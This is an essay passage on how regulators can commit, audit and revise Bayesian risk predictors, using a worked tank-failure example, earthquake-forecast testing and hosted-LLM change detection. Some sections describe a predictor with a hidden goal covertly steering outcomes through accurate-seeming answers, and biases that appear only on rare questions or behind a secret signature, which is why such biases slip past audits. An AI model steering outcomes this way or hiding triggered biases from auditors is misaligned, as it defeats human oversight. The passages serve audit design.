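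The designer should therefore measure the variation on questions like those the predictor will face. If ten seeds give estimates of the tank's risk from 1.8% to 4.1%, a single answer of 1.9% is weak evidence that the tank is safe. She should report all ten answers and combine them by a rule she fixed in advance.

The seed hardly matters for some simpler models. Regularised logistic regression, for example, has a single best setting of the weights, and training approaches it from any starting point. A checker can also confirm that a proposed setting is close to the best one without repeating the training. Bell and colleagues use this check to prove that a developer followed rules that protect people's privacy. For a model of roughly the size needed to recognise handwritten digits, their proof took three hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method. Their method deliberately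 adds random noise, so it must also stop the developer from choosing the noise.

### Partial remedies

**The designer and the regulator can draw the training seed jointly.** The designer commits to a random number, the regulator publishes another, and the designer then reveals hers. The seed is a hash of the two. Neither side can steer the result, because each must fix its number before learning the other's. A public source of random numbers can replace the regulator.

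As in a lottery over priors, the designer has to fix the data and training procedure before the draw and accept the first result. The seed also has to determine the randomness in every training stage. If rounding lets two runs with the same seed end differently, she can repeat the run and keep the result she prefers. Exact arithmetic would prevent this. However, a joint draw doesn't correct for data that favour her client with every seed.

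**Retraining by a second party.** The regulator could train its own network from the committed data and procedure, with its own seed, and use that network's answer. The designer then gains nothing by searching through seeds, because the regulator doesn't use hers. The two networks also don't have to match exactly. This seems the best remedy for a network like TabICLv2, where a training run costs less than $2,000. Few regulators could afford to retrain a large language model. They could repeat just the final stage of training from a public checkpoint, but any slant from the earlier stages would remain. The second party also has to see the training data, which may rule out retraining on medical records.

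**Data chosen by rivals.** The operator and the residents could each supply half of the training data. With a prior-fitted network, each side writes a generator, and the training program picks one at random for every dataset. The network then learns the average of the two priors, so Beta(1, 99) from the operator and Beta(5, 95) from the residents again give 1.9%.

Mixing generators may also make a network more accurate. *Seldon TFM family* reports that an earlier study of a network called Mitra found that mixtures work better when their generators are varied and distinct from one another. But rivals' generators won't necessarily differ where it matters. If neither side knows about the bad welds, both generators will leave them out.

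Half of the influence is harder to define for text. One side could supply a million copies of the same claim, or documents that affect only questions about a single plant. A token limit would not prevent either. Each side should at least be able to search the other's contribution before training starts.

### The EU's training-data summary

The EU's AI Act already requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. It would generally cover a large language model that generated hypotheses for a small tank predictor, but not the predictor itself.

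In the European Commission's template, published in July 2025, companies list their main collections of data and give the overall size in broad ranges. For text collected from the web, most companies have to list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content they took from each. They also describe other sources, such as licensed data, users' data and text written by AI models, and explain how they dealt with copyright and illegal content.

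A resident could look up whether an operators' association is among the domains listed in a summary, which she couldn't learn from an unopened hash commitment to the full dataset. But the summary doesn't commit the company to a particular dataset. It contains no hash of the documents and no proof that they produced the weights, and it doesn't state how often each document appeared in training. A company could repeat the association's reliability report 100 times in the training data without changing the list of domains. To let an auditor check for that, the company could publish a commitment to the complete dataset, including repetitions, alongside the summary.

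## Testing a committed prior for bias

Before the designer files her predictor, she can use any test to adjust the prior until it passes. Once she has filed it, other people can test it as much as they like, and she can't change it in response. Some kinds of bias are easy to find this way, but a slant that affects only a few answers is very hard to find.

### Asking the predictor before it sees the data

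In a *prior predictive check*, an auditor gives the predictor no records, asks how often something happens, and compares the answer with the known base rate.

With no records, Beta(1, 1) implies that half of all tanks fail within ten years. It also makes every number of failures among 20 tanks equally likely, so it gives a 52% chance that ten or more of them fail, which people who work with tanks would reject.

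The check can also detect exaggeration in the other direction, such as an operator replacing Beta(1, 99) with Beta(1, 9999). The 20 clean records aren't enough to reveal this, but a base rate is. Suppose the regulator also has ten-year records for 500 tanks of an older design, 15 of which failed. The auditor asks the predictor about that design without showing it the records. Under Beta(1, 9999), the chance of even one failure among 500 tanks is about 5%, and 15 failures are practically impossible. Under Beta(1, 99), the chance of 15 or more is about 6%, so that prior looks somewhat optimistic but not absurd.

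The operator will probably object that the older tanks had thinner walls, so someone has to decide which base rates are relevant. If the designer knows in advance which ones will be used, she can make the prior match them and bias it elsewhere. The auditor should therefore choose them after the commitment, from records outside the designer's dataset. Checking subgroups also helps, because a prior that gives the client's tanks a 0.1% chance of failing and a competitor's tanks 1.9% will match an overall base rate of 1% if each company owns half the tanks.

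A prior fitted to a lot of data can still do badly on this check. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a small predictor with a Beta prior, which estimates how often an AI system will succeed on a set of test tasks. They fitted the means of its priors to about 17.7 million public test results. They measured its accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower is better. Without any outcomes from the system being tested, the predictor scored 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%. After 31 outcomes, its score improved to 0.174.

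### Reporting the answer under several priors

A *sensitivity report* gives the answer under several named priors, using the same data each time, and states whether the decision changes. For the tank, leaving out the bad batch, it could look like this:

| Prior | Probability it gave to 20 clean records | Estimate after those records | Decision at the 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 4.8% | 4.5% | Fail |
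| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 12.5% | 2.4% | Fail |
| Beta(1, 99) | 83% | 0.8% | Pass |

The estimates range from 0.8% to 4.5%, with the limit in between, so the 20 records are not enough to show whether the tank meets the limit. A regulator who passes the tank should know that they are relying on an engineer's memory of similar equipment, though doing so may be reasonable.

The report is more useful if it also states where the decision changes. Among priors with one imaginary failure, the tank passes with at least 30 imaginary survivals, which means a prior failure rate of about 3.2% or less. If the designer includes the bad batch and uses Beta(1, 99) for ordinary tanks, the tank passes only if its chance of coming from that batch is below 4%. A regulator can ask a welding expert whether 4% is too low, which is easier to answer than a question about a Beta distribution.

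For priors of equal strength, a formula gives the remaining disagreement. If two Beta priors each count κ imaginary observations and have means m and m′, then after n real observations their estimates differ by

κ/(κ + n) × |m − m′|

Ergun and colleagues use this to explain why their predictor recovers so quickly from a poor start. Its prior counts as two observations, so after 31 outcomes only 6% of the original difference remains. When they replayed the same outcomes with prior means from 10% to 90%, the final Brier scores all fell between 0.174 and 0.175. In the replay, a prior mean of 50% did marginally better over the whole test than the fitted means, so the millions of public results brought no improvement on average. However, for 46 of the 79 test cases, the predictor had no suitable history of the particular system and used an overall mean.

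The tank's priors are much stronger. Beta(1, 99) and Beta(5, 95) each carry as much weight as 100 observed tanks, and their means start 4 percentage points apart. After 20 records the means are still 3.3 points apart, and it takes 700 records to bring them within half a point.

Someone other than the designer should name the priors, because the designer could list five that all favour her client. That person should also name hypotheses. All three priors in the table leave out the bad batch, and adding it with a 10% probability moves the range to between 3.75% and 7.1%. The tank then fails under every prior, so the apparent disagreement about the decision came from a missing hypothesis.

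For a trained network, adding a prior to the report may require another training run. If a predictor lists the statements behind its answer, as Scientist AI can, the auditor can run a version of the test with less computation by changing the probability of one statement and recalculating. For example, raising the chance of the bad batch from 10% to 30% raises the estimate for the tank from 3.75% to 9.6%.

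### Separating the data from the prior

The *Bayes factor* measures how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(data | first hypothesis) / P(data | second hypothesis)

The fraction on the right is the Bayes factor. The 20 clean records give a Bayes factor of 6.7 for sound welds (a 1% failure rate) against flawed ones (10%). If the designer's language describes sound welds in ten fewer bits, the posterior odds are about 6,900 to 1. The data contributed less than 3 bits to those odds and the choice of language contributed 10, but a regulator who sees only the final odds might think the inspections had produced overwhelming evidence.

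None of the 20 recorded tanks came from the bad batch, so the Bayes factor for it is exactly 1. The 10% therefore comes entirely from the prior, and it accounts for 3 of the 3.75 percentage points in the committed answer.

A Bayes factor depends only on the data and the data model when both hypotheses specify an exact failure rate. Suppose "flawed" instead means that any rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The probability of 20 clean records if the welds are flawed then falls from 12% to 4.8%, because the hypothesis gives much of its weight to rates such as 60% that the records rule out. The Bayes factor for sound welds therefore rises from 6.7 to 17 on the same records. A designer can make weak evidence look stronger by describing the rival hypothesis vaguely, so she should publish the assumed rates with the factor.

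### Earthquake forecasts run by a testing centre

The most direct test of a committed predictor is to compare its answers with what happens later. Earthquake scientists have organised such tests since 2006. In *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*, Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018) trace the CSEP programme to a project in which research groups submitted five-year forecasts for California before 1 January 2006. By 2018, CSEP's testing centres in California, New Zealand, Japan and Europe were testing over 400 models and model versions.

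The founders of the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) distrusted tests on past earthquakes, because a modeller who already knows the record can build its features into a model without noticing. CSEP participants agree beforehand on the region, the magnitudes, the data source and the scoring method. A submission must leave the modeller "zero degrees of freedom", meaning nothing to adjust afterwards.

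*A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that produced daily forecasts for California from 2007 to 2018. Research groups submitted computer code, which staff at the testing centre installed on a development machine to check that it reproduced forecasts made elsewhere. They then ran it on a second machine for weeks or months to test its stability. After that, a third machine ran it automatically every day without the modellers' involvement. Each forecast gave the expected number of earthquakes in 391,782 combinations of place and magnitude. The code could use every earthquake up to midnight, but nobody updated its parameters.

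A tank predictor that keeps its prior and updates on new inspections by a fixed rule would work the same way. Because the modellers don't run the code, the testing centre also prevents them from looking at an answer before deciding whether to submit it, which a published hash can't do.

Bayona, Serafini and colleagues published the results in August 2026 in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*. They compared 51,625 forecasts from 27 models with 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more, and concentrated on the 21 models that covered this whole range of magnitudes.

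| What the test compares | Models consistent with the earthquakes, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Total number, assuming a Poisson distribution | 2 |
| Total number, assuming a negative binomial distribution | 20 |
| Locations | 15 |
| Magnitudes, by CSEP's own test | 21 |
| Magnitudes, by a second test | 20 |

The first two rows use the same forecasts and the same earthquakes. In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean, so a forecast of 678 earthquakes, which one of the models made, should typically be off by about √678, or 26. The actual total was 579. The model was off by 99, almost four times the typical error, and it failed the test. But one earthquake often triggers others, so totals vary much more than they would under a Poisson distribution. The negative binomial distribution has a second parameter for this extra variation, and the same model passed when the test used it.

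There were good reasons to prefer the second distribution. In *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*, Werner, Zechar and colleagues (2010) had already shown that the Poisson assumption was wrong for Italy, where four of 20 five-year periods fell outside the range that should have contained 95% of them. Still, the choice of test affected the main reported result. In the abstract of an earlier preprint, *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, about a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes. The published abstract gives about 95%, for the same number of models and earthquakes. A regulator who wants to test a committed predictor should therefore also fix the test and the pass mark in advance.

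Whatever the choice of distribution, all the models' available forecasts were too low on the days when four large sequences began. But over the two weeks after most of the large events, more than 80% of the models matched the daily counts.

Two of the models in the experiment differed only in how widely they spread the influence of past earthquakes over the map, and from 2013 to 2016 the one with the narrower spread did significantly better. A predictor's designer could likewise test the effect of a single entry by committing to two versions that differ only in that entry, provided she says beforehand which version counts.

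### Mistakes, lost files and old data

Freezing a model also preserves any mistakes in it. Bayona and colleagues found that one of the models of larger earthquakes gave a long-term rate more than 4,000 times as high as the rate its developers had published, and they recommend a review of its code. In Italy, several groups had calibrated their models on a different magnitude scale from the one used in the test, so the models predicted too many earthquakes. Werner and colleagues discovered this only after the deadline, when they checked the submitted forecasts against old data. If they had waited for new earthquakes, the test would have rejected those models because of a clerical error, and the result would have revealed little about the theories behind them.

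Record-keeping failed in places too. Bayona, Serafini and colleagues report in *Supplementary material to "Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency"* that processing failures permanently destroyed some of the Californian forecasts, especially from 2016 onwards, and that one of the best early models had to stop because of a software licence. Serafini and colleagues found that four models had two different forecasts recorded for the same day. They compared these with the forecasts for neighbouring days and, if neither looked better, kept the newer one. This affected only five days, but it reintroduced a small choice after the earthquakes had happened. A public log of a predictor's answers would have settled which forecast counted.

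Serafini and colleagues also warn that information can leak from the future when people test new models on these old earthquakes, so developers should train their models only on data from before the test period. Leakage is a serious problem for a predictor trained on large amounts of text. If an auditor asks it about tanks that failed in 2020 and its training data include the accident reports, a good score means very little.

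### How long rare events take to separate models

Werner and colleagues tested the Italian models on periods of different lengths. The models' magnitude forecasts were so similar that the test rejected none of them, even over 57 years with 83 earthquakes. Over 106 years with 183 earthquakes, it rejected four of the twelve, mostly because they gave the largest earthquakes too low a probability. Only three earthquakes in that period reached magnitude 7. Even this test was generous, since the modellers had built the models using part of the same record.

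Extreme overconfidence is much quicker to expose. One forecast gave zero probability to earthquakes above magnitude 6.25 in a part of western Sicily where the magnitude 6.39 Belice earthquake had happened in 1968. A single event was enough to reject that forecast. Other models gave extremely low rates to about half the map, and could lose more from one earthquake in such an area than they had gained from all their good forecasts.

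A designer is therefore more likely to avoid detection if her estimates are somewhat too low rather than absurdly low. Suppose she claims that tanks fail 0.83% of the time when the true rate is 3.75%. On average, the regulator would have to watch about 110 tanks for ten years before the evidence favoured the true rate by 20 to 1. For a disaster where both rates are 100 times lower, the regulator would have to watch about 11,000 tanks over the same period.

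The Californian data also included few larger earthquakes. When Bayona and colleagues compared the models for magnitude 4.95 and above, they had seven earthquakes in one period and six in another. Schorlemmer and colleagues regard lack of data as the main limit on testing and don't settle how long a test of a 50-year model must run. Waiting the full 50 years isn't practical, but a shorter test gives only a partial answer.

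### Why consequence-invariance does not detect a biased prior

Bengio and colleagues define a condition that seems able to reveal covert steering. They call a predictor *consequence-invariant* if it doesn't favour one future over another when the prior treats them as interchangeable. Their main example is a random walk.

A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. The predictor announces the probability of a step to the right, and any announcement between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability. A predictor with a hidden goal of getting the marker to +10 could announce 75% whenever the marker is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. The marker would drift to +10, and all the predictions would be accurate.

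To rule this out, Bengio and colleagues consider every rearrangement σ of the possible futures that leaves the past alone and keeps all prior probabilities the same. A consequence-invariant predictor Q satisfies

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ, where x is the context and y the statement in question. In the random walk, one such rearrangement swaps left and right. If the predictor announces 75% for a step to the right at +3, it must announce 25% at −3. The predictor that steers towards +10 announces 75% in both places, so it violates the condition. One that steers towards 0 does not, because 0 is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

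The definition allows swapping left and right only because the swap leaves the prior probabilities unchanged. In the example, the prior makes all possible announcements equally likely. Suppose we replace it with a prior that assigns probability 1 to the predictor making exactly the announcements that lead to +10. The swap now changes the prior probabilities, so the definition no longer includes it. The predictor that steers towards +10 is then the correct posterior, and it satisfies the condition.

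The same thing happens with any prior. Because σ leaves the data Dₙ alone and preserves P₀,

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy, σx, Dₙ) / P₀(σx, Dₙ) = P₀(y, x, Dₙ) / P₀(x, Dₙ) = Pₙ(y | x)

This proof does not require P₀ to be fair. Bengio and colleagues conclude in a footnote that if the posterior satisfies a version of the condition, that version must depend on the prior. For the tank, Beta(1, 99) gives failure and survival very different probabilities, so no permitted rearrangement can simply swap them, and an answer of 0.8% doesn't violate the condition.

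Covert steering works through a correct posterior, so it always passes the condition. Bengio and colleagues use the condition to keep training from rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers, and it may well be useful for that, but they don't offer it as a practical test of a finished predictor. An auditor looking for a biased prior would learn more from a sensitivity report. For example, recalculating the random walk with the even prior would make the drift towards +10 disappear.

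### Biases that tests miss

Some predictions can never be checked against outcomes. If the predictor gives a competitor's tank a 5% chance of failing, the regulator takes it out of service, and nobody finds out whether it would have lasted. Only the tanks that pass can be counted, so a designer can overstate the risk of the competitor's tanks with little fear of being contradicted. The same applies to a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's action, because no one sees whether the action would have caused harm.

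Two hypotheses can also fit all past data equally well but make different predictions about the future. Suppose the plant will start storing a new chemical next year. One hypothesis is that the welds will hold as before, and another is that the chemical will corrode them. Both give the 20 old records the same probability, so the Bayes factor is 1, and it would still be 1 after 20,000 such records. Until the chemical arrives or somebody tests it on a weld, the odds between the hypotheses will stay at the prior odds the designer chose.

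A bias confined to rare questions can escape even when all the answers are available. If one question in 100,000 has a biased answer, the chance that 1,000 random test questions include at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 1%

A predictor that answers ten million questions a year would still give about 100 biased answers. The auditor would need to check about 300,000 random questions to have a 95% chance of encountering one, and would then have to recognise the bias. If 1,000 random answers are all sound, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about three answers in 1,000 are biased.

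Unintentional errors can go undetected in the same way. Bengio and colleagues point out that their argument for cautious predictions applies to the questions people are likely to ask, so a trained predictor may remain overconfident on some rare questions.

An auditor is much more likely to find bias by considering who would benefit from it and testing questions that affect them. If one in 50 questions about this operator's tanks is biased, a random sample of about 150 of those questions has a 95% chance of including a biased one. This works only if the auditor can guess where to look, and it doesn't help against a bias that appears only when a question contains a secret signature.

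## Revising a committed prior

If nobody may ever change a predictor, it will sooner or later give answers that its designer knows are wrong, because inspectors collect new records, programmers find mistakes, and someone thinks of an explanation that isn't in the hypothesis space. But a change can also let the designer choose again after seeing the questions and the old answers. How much freedom she gets depends on the kind of change.

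### Updates, corrections and revisions

Suppose the tank predictor goes through these versions:

| Version | What the designer changed | Kind of change | Estimate for the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | | 3.75% |
| 2 | Added 30 new tank records, one of them a failure | Update | 4.2% |
| 3 | Reclassified that failure, which was only a minor leak | Correction | 3.6% |
| 4 | Lowered the chance of the bad batch from 10% to 4% | Revision | 1.8% |

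An update adds data and keeps the prior, so Bayes' rule determines the result. Adding the records one at a time or all at once gives the same 4.2%, and anyone can check it. The designer could still gain by choosing when to update or which records to add, so the commitment should set a schedule, such as every January, and require each update to include all the new records in the regulator's register. In the Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues describe any later dataset as an enlargement of the earlier one, so dropping an old record would not count as an update.

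A correction makes the predictor match its own record again. Under the tank record, minor leaks don't count as failures, so there was only one way to fix the mistake. If a mistake could be fixed in several ways, choosing among them is a revision. The designer can also influence which mistakes are found. If she checks the program only when her client complains, she will mostly find the mistakes that hurt her client. To prevent this, the regulator can let anyone report mistakes and require her to fix all of them.

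A revision changes the prior or the hypothesis space, and the record doesn't determine the new figure. For example, the tank passes with a prior of 4% on the bad batch, but with 6% it would get 2.4% and fail.

### A hypothesis invented after the failures

Suppose instead that three of the 30 new tanks failed. If we leave out the bad batch to keep the arithmetic simple, the estimate for the client's tank rises to 2.7%. The designer then notices that all three failed tanks stood by the sea, and that only one of the other 47 tanks did. She proposes that sea air corrodes tanks, causing half of all coastal tanks to fail within ten years. If she is right, the three failures have no bearing on her client's tank, which is inland, and the estimate for it should be 0.7%.

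Her hypothesis makes the 50 records about 34,000 times as probable as the original model does, but the answer still depends on the prior she gives it.

| Prior for the sea-air hypothesis | Posterior | Estimate for the inland tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 77% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 230,300 | 13% | 2.4% |

Someone could propose that the four tanks that failed, listed by serial number, are defective. This would fit the records exactly as well as sea air does, but nobody would take it seriously, because it is one of 230,300 possible lists of four tanks out of 50, and one can make up such a list after any set of failures. Sea air is more plausible because engineers know that salt corrodes steel, and one of them might have given it 1 in 100 if asked beforehand. Nobody asked, so whoever sets the prior now already knows which tanks failed. If they raise it because the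 hypothesis fits so well, they count the same records twice, since the likelihood already includes the fit.

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) points out that, strictly speaking, a Bayesian has to choose the hypotheses before seeing the data, which scientists seldom do. This is close to the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980.

Rejecting every late hypothesis would be a mistake. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's theory of 1915 accounted for the difference, and physicists rightly took this as strong support. Einstein had no constant he could tune to fit Mercury, whereas the tank designer could adjust both the failure rate of coastal tanks and how near the sea a tank must be to count as coastal.

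### Choosing a prior for a late hypothesis

A designer can reserve part of the prior for hypotheses that nobody has listed yet. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that every possible hypothesis needs a prior above zero, and the reserve lets the designer give one to each hypothesis added later. If the designer reserves 5% and gives each new hypothesis half of what remains, the first gets 2.5%, the second gets 1.25%, and the reserve never runs out.

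This rule takes no account of plausibility. If somebody proposed the list of serial numbers first, it would get 2.5% and the tank would pass. An operator who feared a particular hypothesis could also file ten silly ones ahead of it, leaving it with a prior of about 1 in 41,000. Until someone names a hypothesis, the reserve doesn't predict anything, because "something else" implies no particular failure rate. The designer therefore also has to choose a stand-in, such as Beta(1, 1).

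A fixed encoding handles plausibility better. A description-length prior gives a weight to every hypothesis that people can write in its language, including those nobody has thought of. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) argues that a universal prior like this avoids the problem of hypotheses that start with zero probability and can never gain any. A factor of 34,000 is about 15 bits, so a new hypothesis overtakes the original model only if its description takes fewer than 15 extra bits. Picking out four tanks from 50 takes about 18 bits, so the list of serial numbers doesn't overtake the original model, but "by the sea" might take only 10 bits and would then overtake it.

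Somebody who has seen the failures must translate the idea into the formal language, and her choice of vocabulary can change how simple the idea is to state. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* gives the well-known example of a language with the word "grue" for things that are green until 2020 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" for the reverse. In that language, it is simpler to say that emeralds will be blue after 2020 than that they will stay green. The designer therefore must not add words after seeing the failures. But if the vocabulary never changes, a truly new idea will need a long description and start with a tiny prior.

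The Scientist AI design makes it harder to tell a revision from a correction. Its formal prior gives every causal model some weight, so it already includes explanations that the Explainer has never proposed. A designer who adds one of these explanations brings the predictor closer to the correct posterior and can call the change a correction. But she chooses which of the many missing explanations to add, so a regulator should treat the change as a revision.

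The strictest answer is to test a late hypothesis only on later data, so that the designer cannot have fitted it to the results. The sea-air hypothesis would start at 1 in 100, and the 50 old records would not count for or against it. The original model now gives the next tank a 2.7% chance of failing, so a new failure by the sea would multiply the odds of the sea-air hypothesis by about 19. Further failures would count for somewhat less, because each one also raises the original model's estimate of the chance of failure. Each new survival by the sea would roughly halve the odds. After three new failures and no survivals, the probability of the sea-air hypothesis would be 97%.

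However, this rule discards good evidence. It would have given Einstein no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit. It is also slow when a tank takes ten years to produce a record, and the delay helps whoever prefers the current estimate. For example, if the client's tank were by the sea, the new hypothesis would raise the estimate for that tank to about 50%, and the client would be happy to wait for more data. A regulator could save time by testing the hypothesis on old records that nobody involved has seen, perhaps from another country. If the tank is near homes, the regulator could reasonably act on the higher estimate in the meantime.

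### Steering through revision

Bengio and colleagues don't allow any part of training to reward or select a predictor because of what its answers cause. This applies to the training objective, the updates and the choice of which saved copy to keep. Later observations of an answer's effects may enter only as ordinary records in a new dataset, for a new training run.

This requirement covers the training process, but it doesn't stop the designer from changing the prior between runs. Suppose the first answer, 3.75%, takes her client's tank out of service, and the client complains. She makes a small, defensible change to the prior that lowers the estimate by a tenth. The client complains again, and she makes another. After six such revisions the estimate is 1.99% and the tank passes. She has selected a predictor by hand based on the effects of its answers, which is the kind of selection the design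 forbids.

Operators notice and complain when a good tank fails the limit, but residents seldom find out when a bad tank passes. So even an honest designer who considers each complaint fairly will tend to move the prior in the operators' favour.

Revising a prior to make it more accurate can introduce errors when the predictions have influenced the outcomes. If a predictor expects eight failures among 1,000 tanks and 40 fail, its designer has good reason to revise the prior. But if a high estimate of the risk of failure leads an operator to reinforce a tank's welds and the tank survives, the estimate will look too high, even though the tank may have survived because of the warning. If the designer then lowers the prior, the next operator may get no warning. The designer should instead add the reinforcement to the data so that the predictor can take it into account. Bengio and colleagues likewise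 rule out choosing among saved copies of a predictor based on their errors after deployment, because this could favour predictors that influence events.

### Amendments to drug trials

Researchers often have to change a drug trial after it has started. In the US, a company generally has to submit a protocol amendment to the FDA and get an ethics committee's approval before making the change. If patients are in immediate danger, the company may make the change first and report it afterwards. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps earlier versions of each entry, so readers can see what changed and when.

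An amendment is most convincing when the people who propose it don't know how it will affect the result. In 2020, researchers running a US government trial of remdesivir for Covid-19 changed the primary outcome from patients' condition on day 15 to the time they took to recover. Evidence from outside the trial suggested that the illness lasted longer than the researchers had assumed. The statisticians who proposed the change didn't know which patients were getting the drug and had seen no outcome data.

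It is hard to keep this kind of information from a predictor's designer, because she can calculate the new answer in a second. The regulator could instead ask a welding expert to set the new probability for the bad batch, without telling the expert which tanks are close to the limit. The exception for emergencies also needs adapting. If a predictor turns out to be passing dangerous tanks, the designer should be able to withdraw it immediately, but a replacement should still go through the normal procedure.

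### A procedure for new versions

A regulator could require the following steps:

1. The designer files the proposed change, says whether it is an update, a correction or a revision, and gives her reasons before anyone runs the new version on real questions.
2. The new version gets the next number and its own commitment, and the old versions remain available.
3. The old and new versions answer the same questions, and the regulator publishes the differences.
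4. The version in force when a question arrived gives the official answer to it.
5. The registry shows how many updates, corrections and revisions there have been.

Filing reasons first lets readers judge whether the designer's reasons would have justified the change if it had moved the answers the other way. "The manufacturer now says that the bad batch was 4% of production" passes this test, but "Operators find the estimates too high" fails because it could only justify lowering them. Filing first doesn't prove that the designer hasn't already tried the new version in private.

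The regulator should compare each new version with version 1 as well as with its predecessor. In the example with six small revisions, each new estimate is a tenth lower than the last, but the final one is just over half the original.

Comparing versions is harder when a predictor's answers vary from run to run. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) dealt with this by first comparing two samples of answers from the same model, which should differ only by noise. He then gave two small language models extra training on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and asked the original and altered models the same questions. The effect appeared only on certain kinds of question, so a single overall score would have missed it. One model reasons before answering, and its answers hardly changed even when three-quarters of the advice was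 harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

A regulator should therefore compare versions separately for each operator's tanks and under every setting the predictor might use. A revision could barely change the average over 500 tanks and still bring ten of the client's tanks below the limit.

Twelve revisions in a year, all in the same direction, would be a warning sign, but a designer who never revises anything may have stopped looking for mistakes. A designer could also reset the count of revisions by launching the next version as a new predictor, so the regulator should decide whether a predictor counts as new.

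### Hosted models that change without notice

Companies that host language models often work very differently. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, each of which gives customers access to one model from one provider. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the next-token probabilities it returned. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. When they asked four providers about some of these changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it made changes regularly.

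The method can't distinguish a new model from a change in hardware or software, so some of the 37 may have been harmless. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test that found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints within 23 days. At least one was clearly a different model, because the provider's public changelog showed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to another with 14 billion. A customer who didn't read the changelog would have kept using the old name without knowing that the model had changed.

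The evidence of change is weaker for dated versions, which providers offer to customers who want a model to stay the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an effect measured with a GPT-4o version dated August 2024 was strong in all eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight in June. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have silently updated the model. But this is a single case, and a fault in the experiment's software could also produce eight exact zeros. Chauvin and colleagues tracked the same dated version from June to December 2025 and detected no change in it or in OpenAI's other endpoints.

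Some changes surprise the providers too. Three times in 2025, the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered standing instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third. The same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified the problem. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model.

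If the tank predictor's hypothesis generator runs on a hosted model, a change like these could stop the generator from proposing the bad batch. The estimate would then drop from about 3.8% to 0.8% without a new version number or a recorded reason. Choosing a model with downloadable weights isn't enough, because 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected such models. The designer has to run her own copy and, as Vaccaro recommends, register any reduction in its numerical precision along with the hash of its weights.
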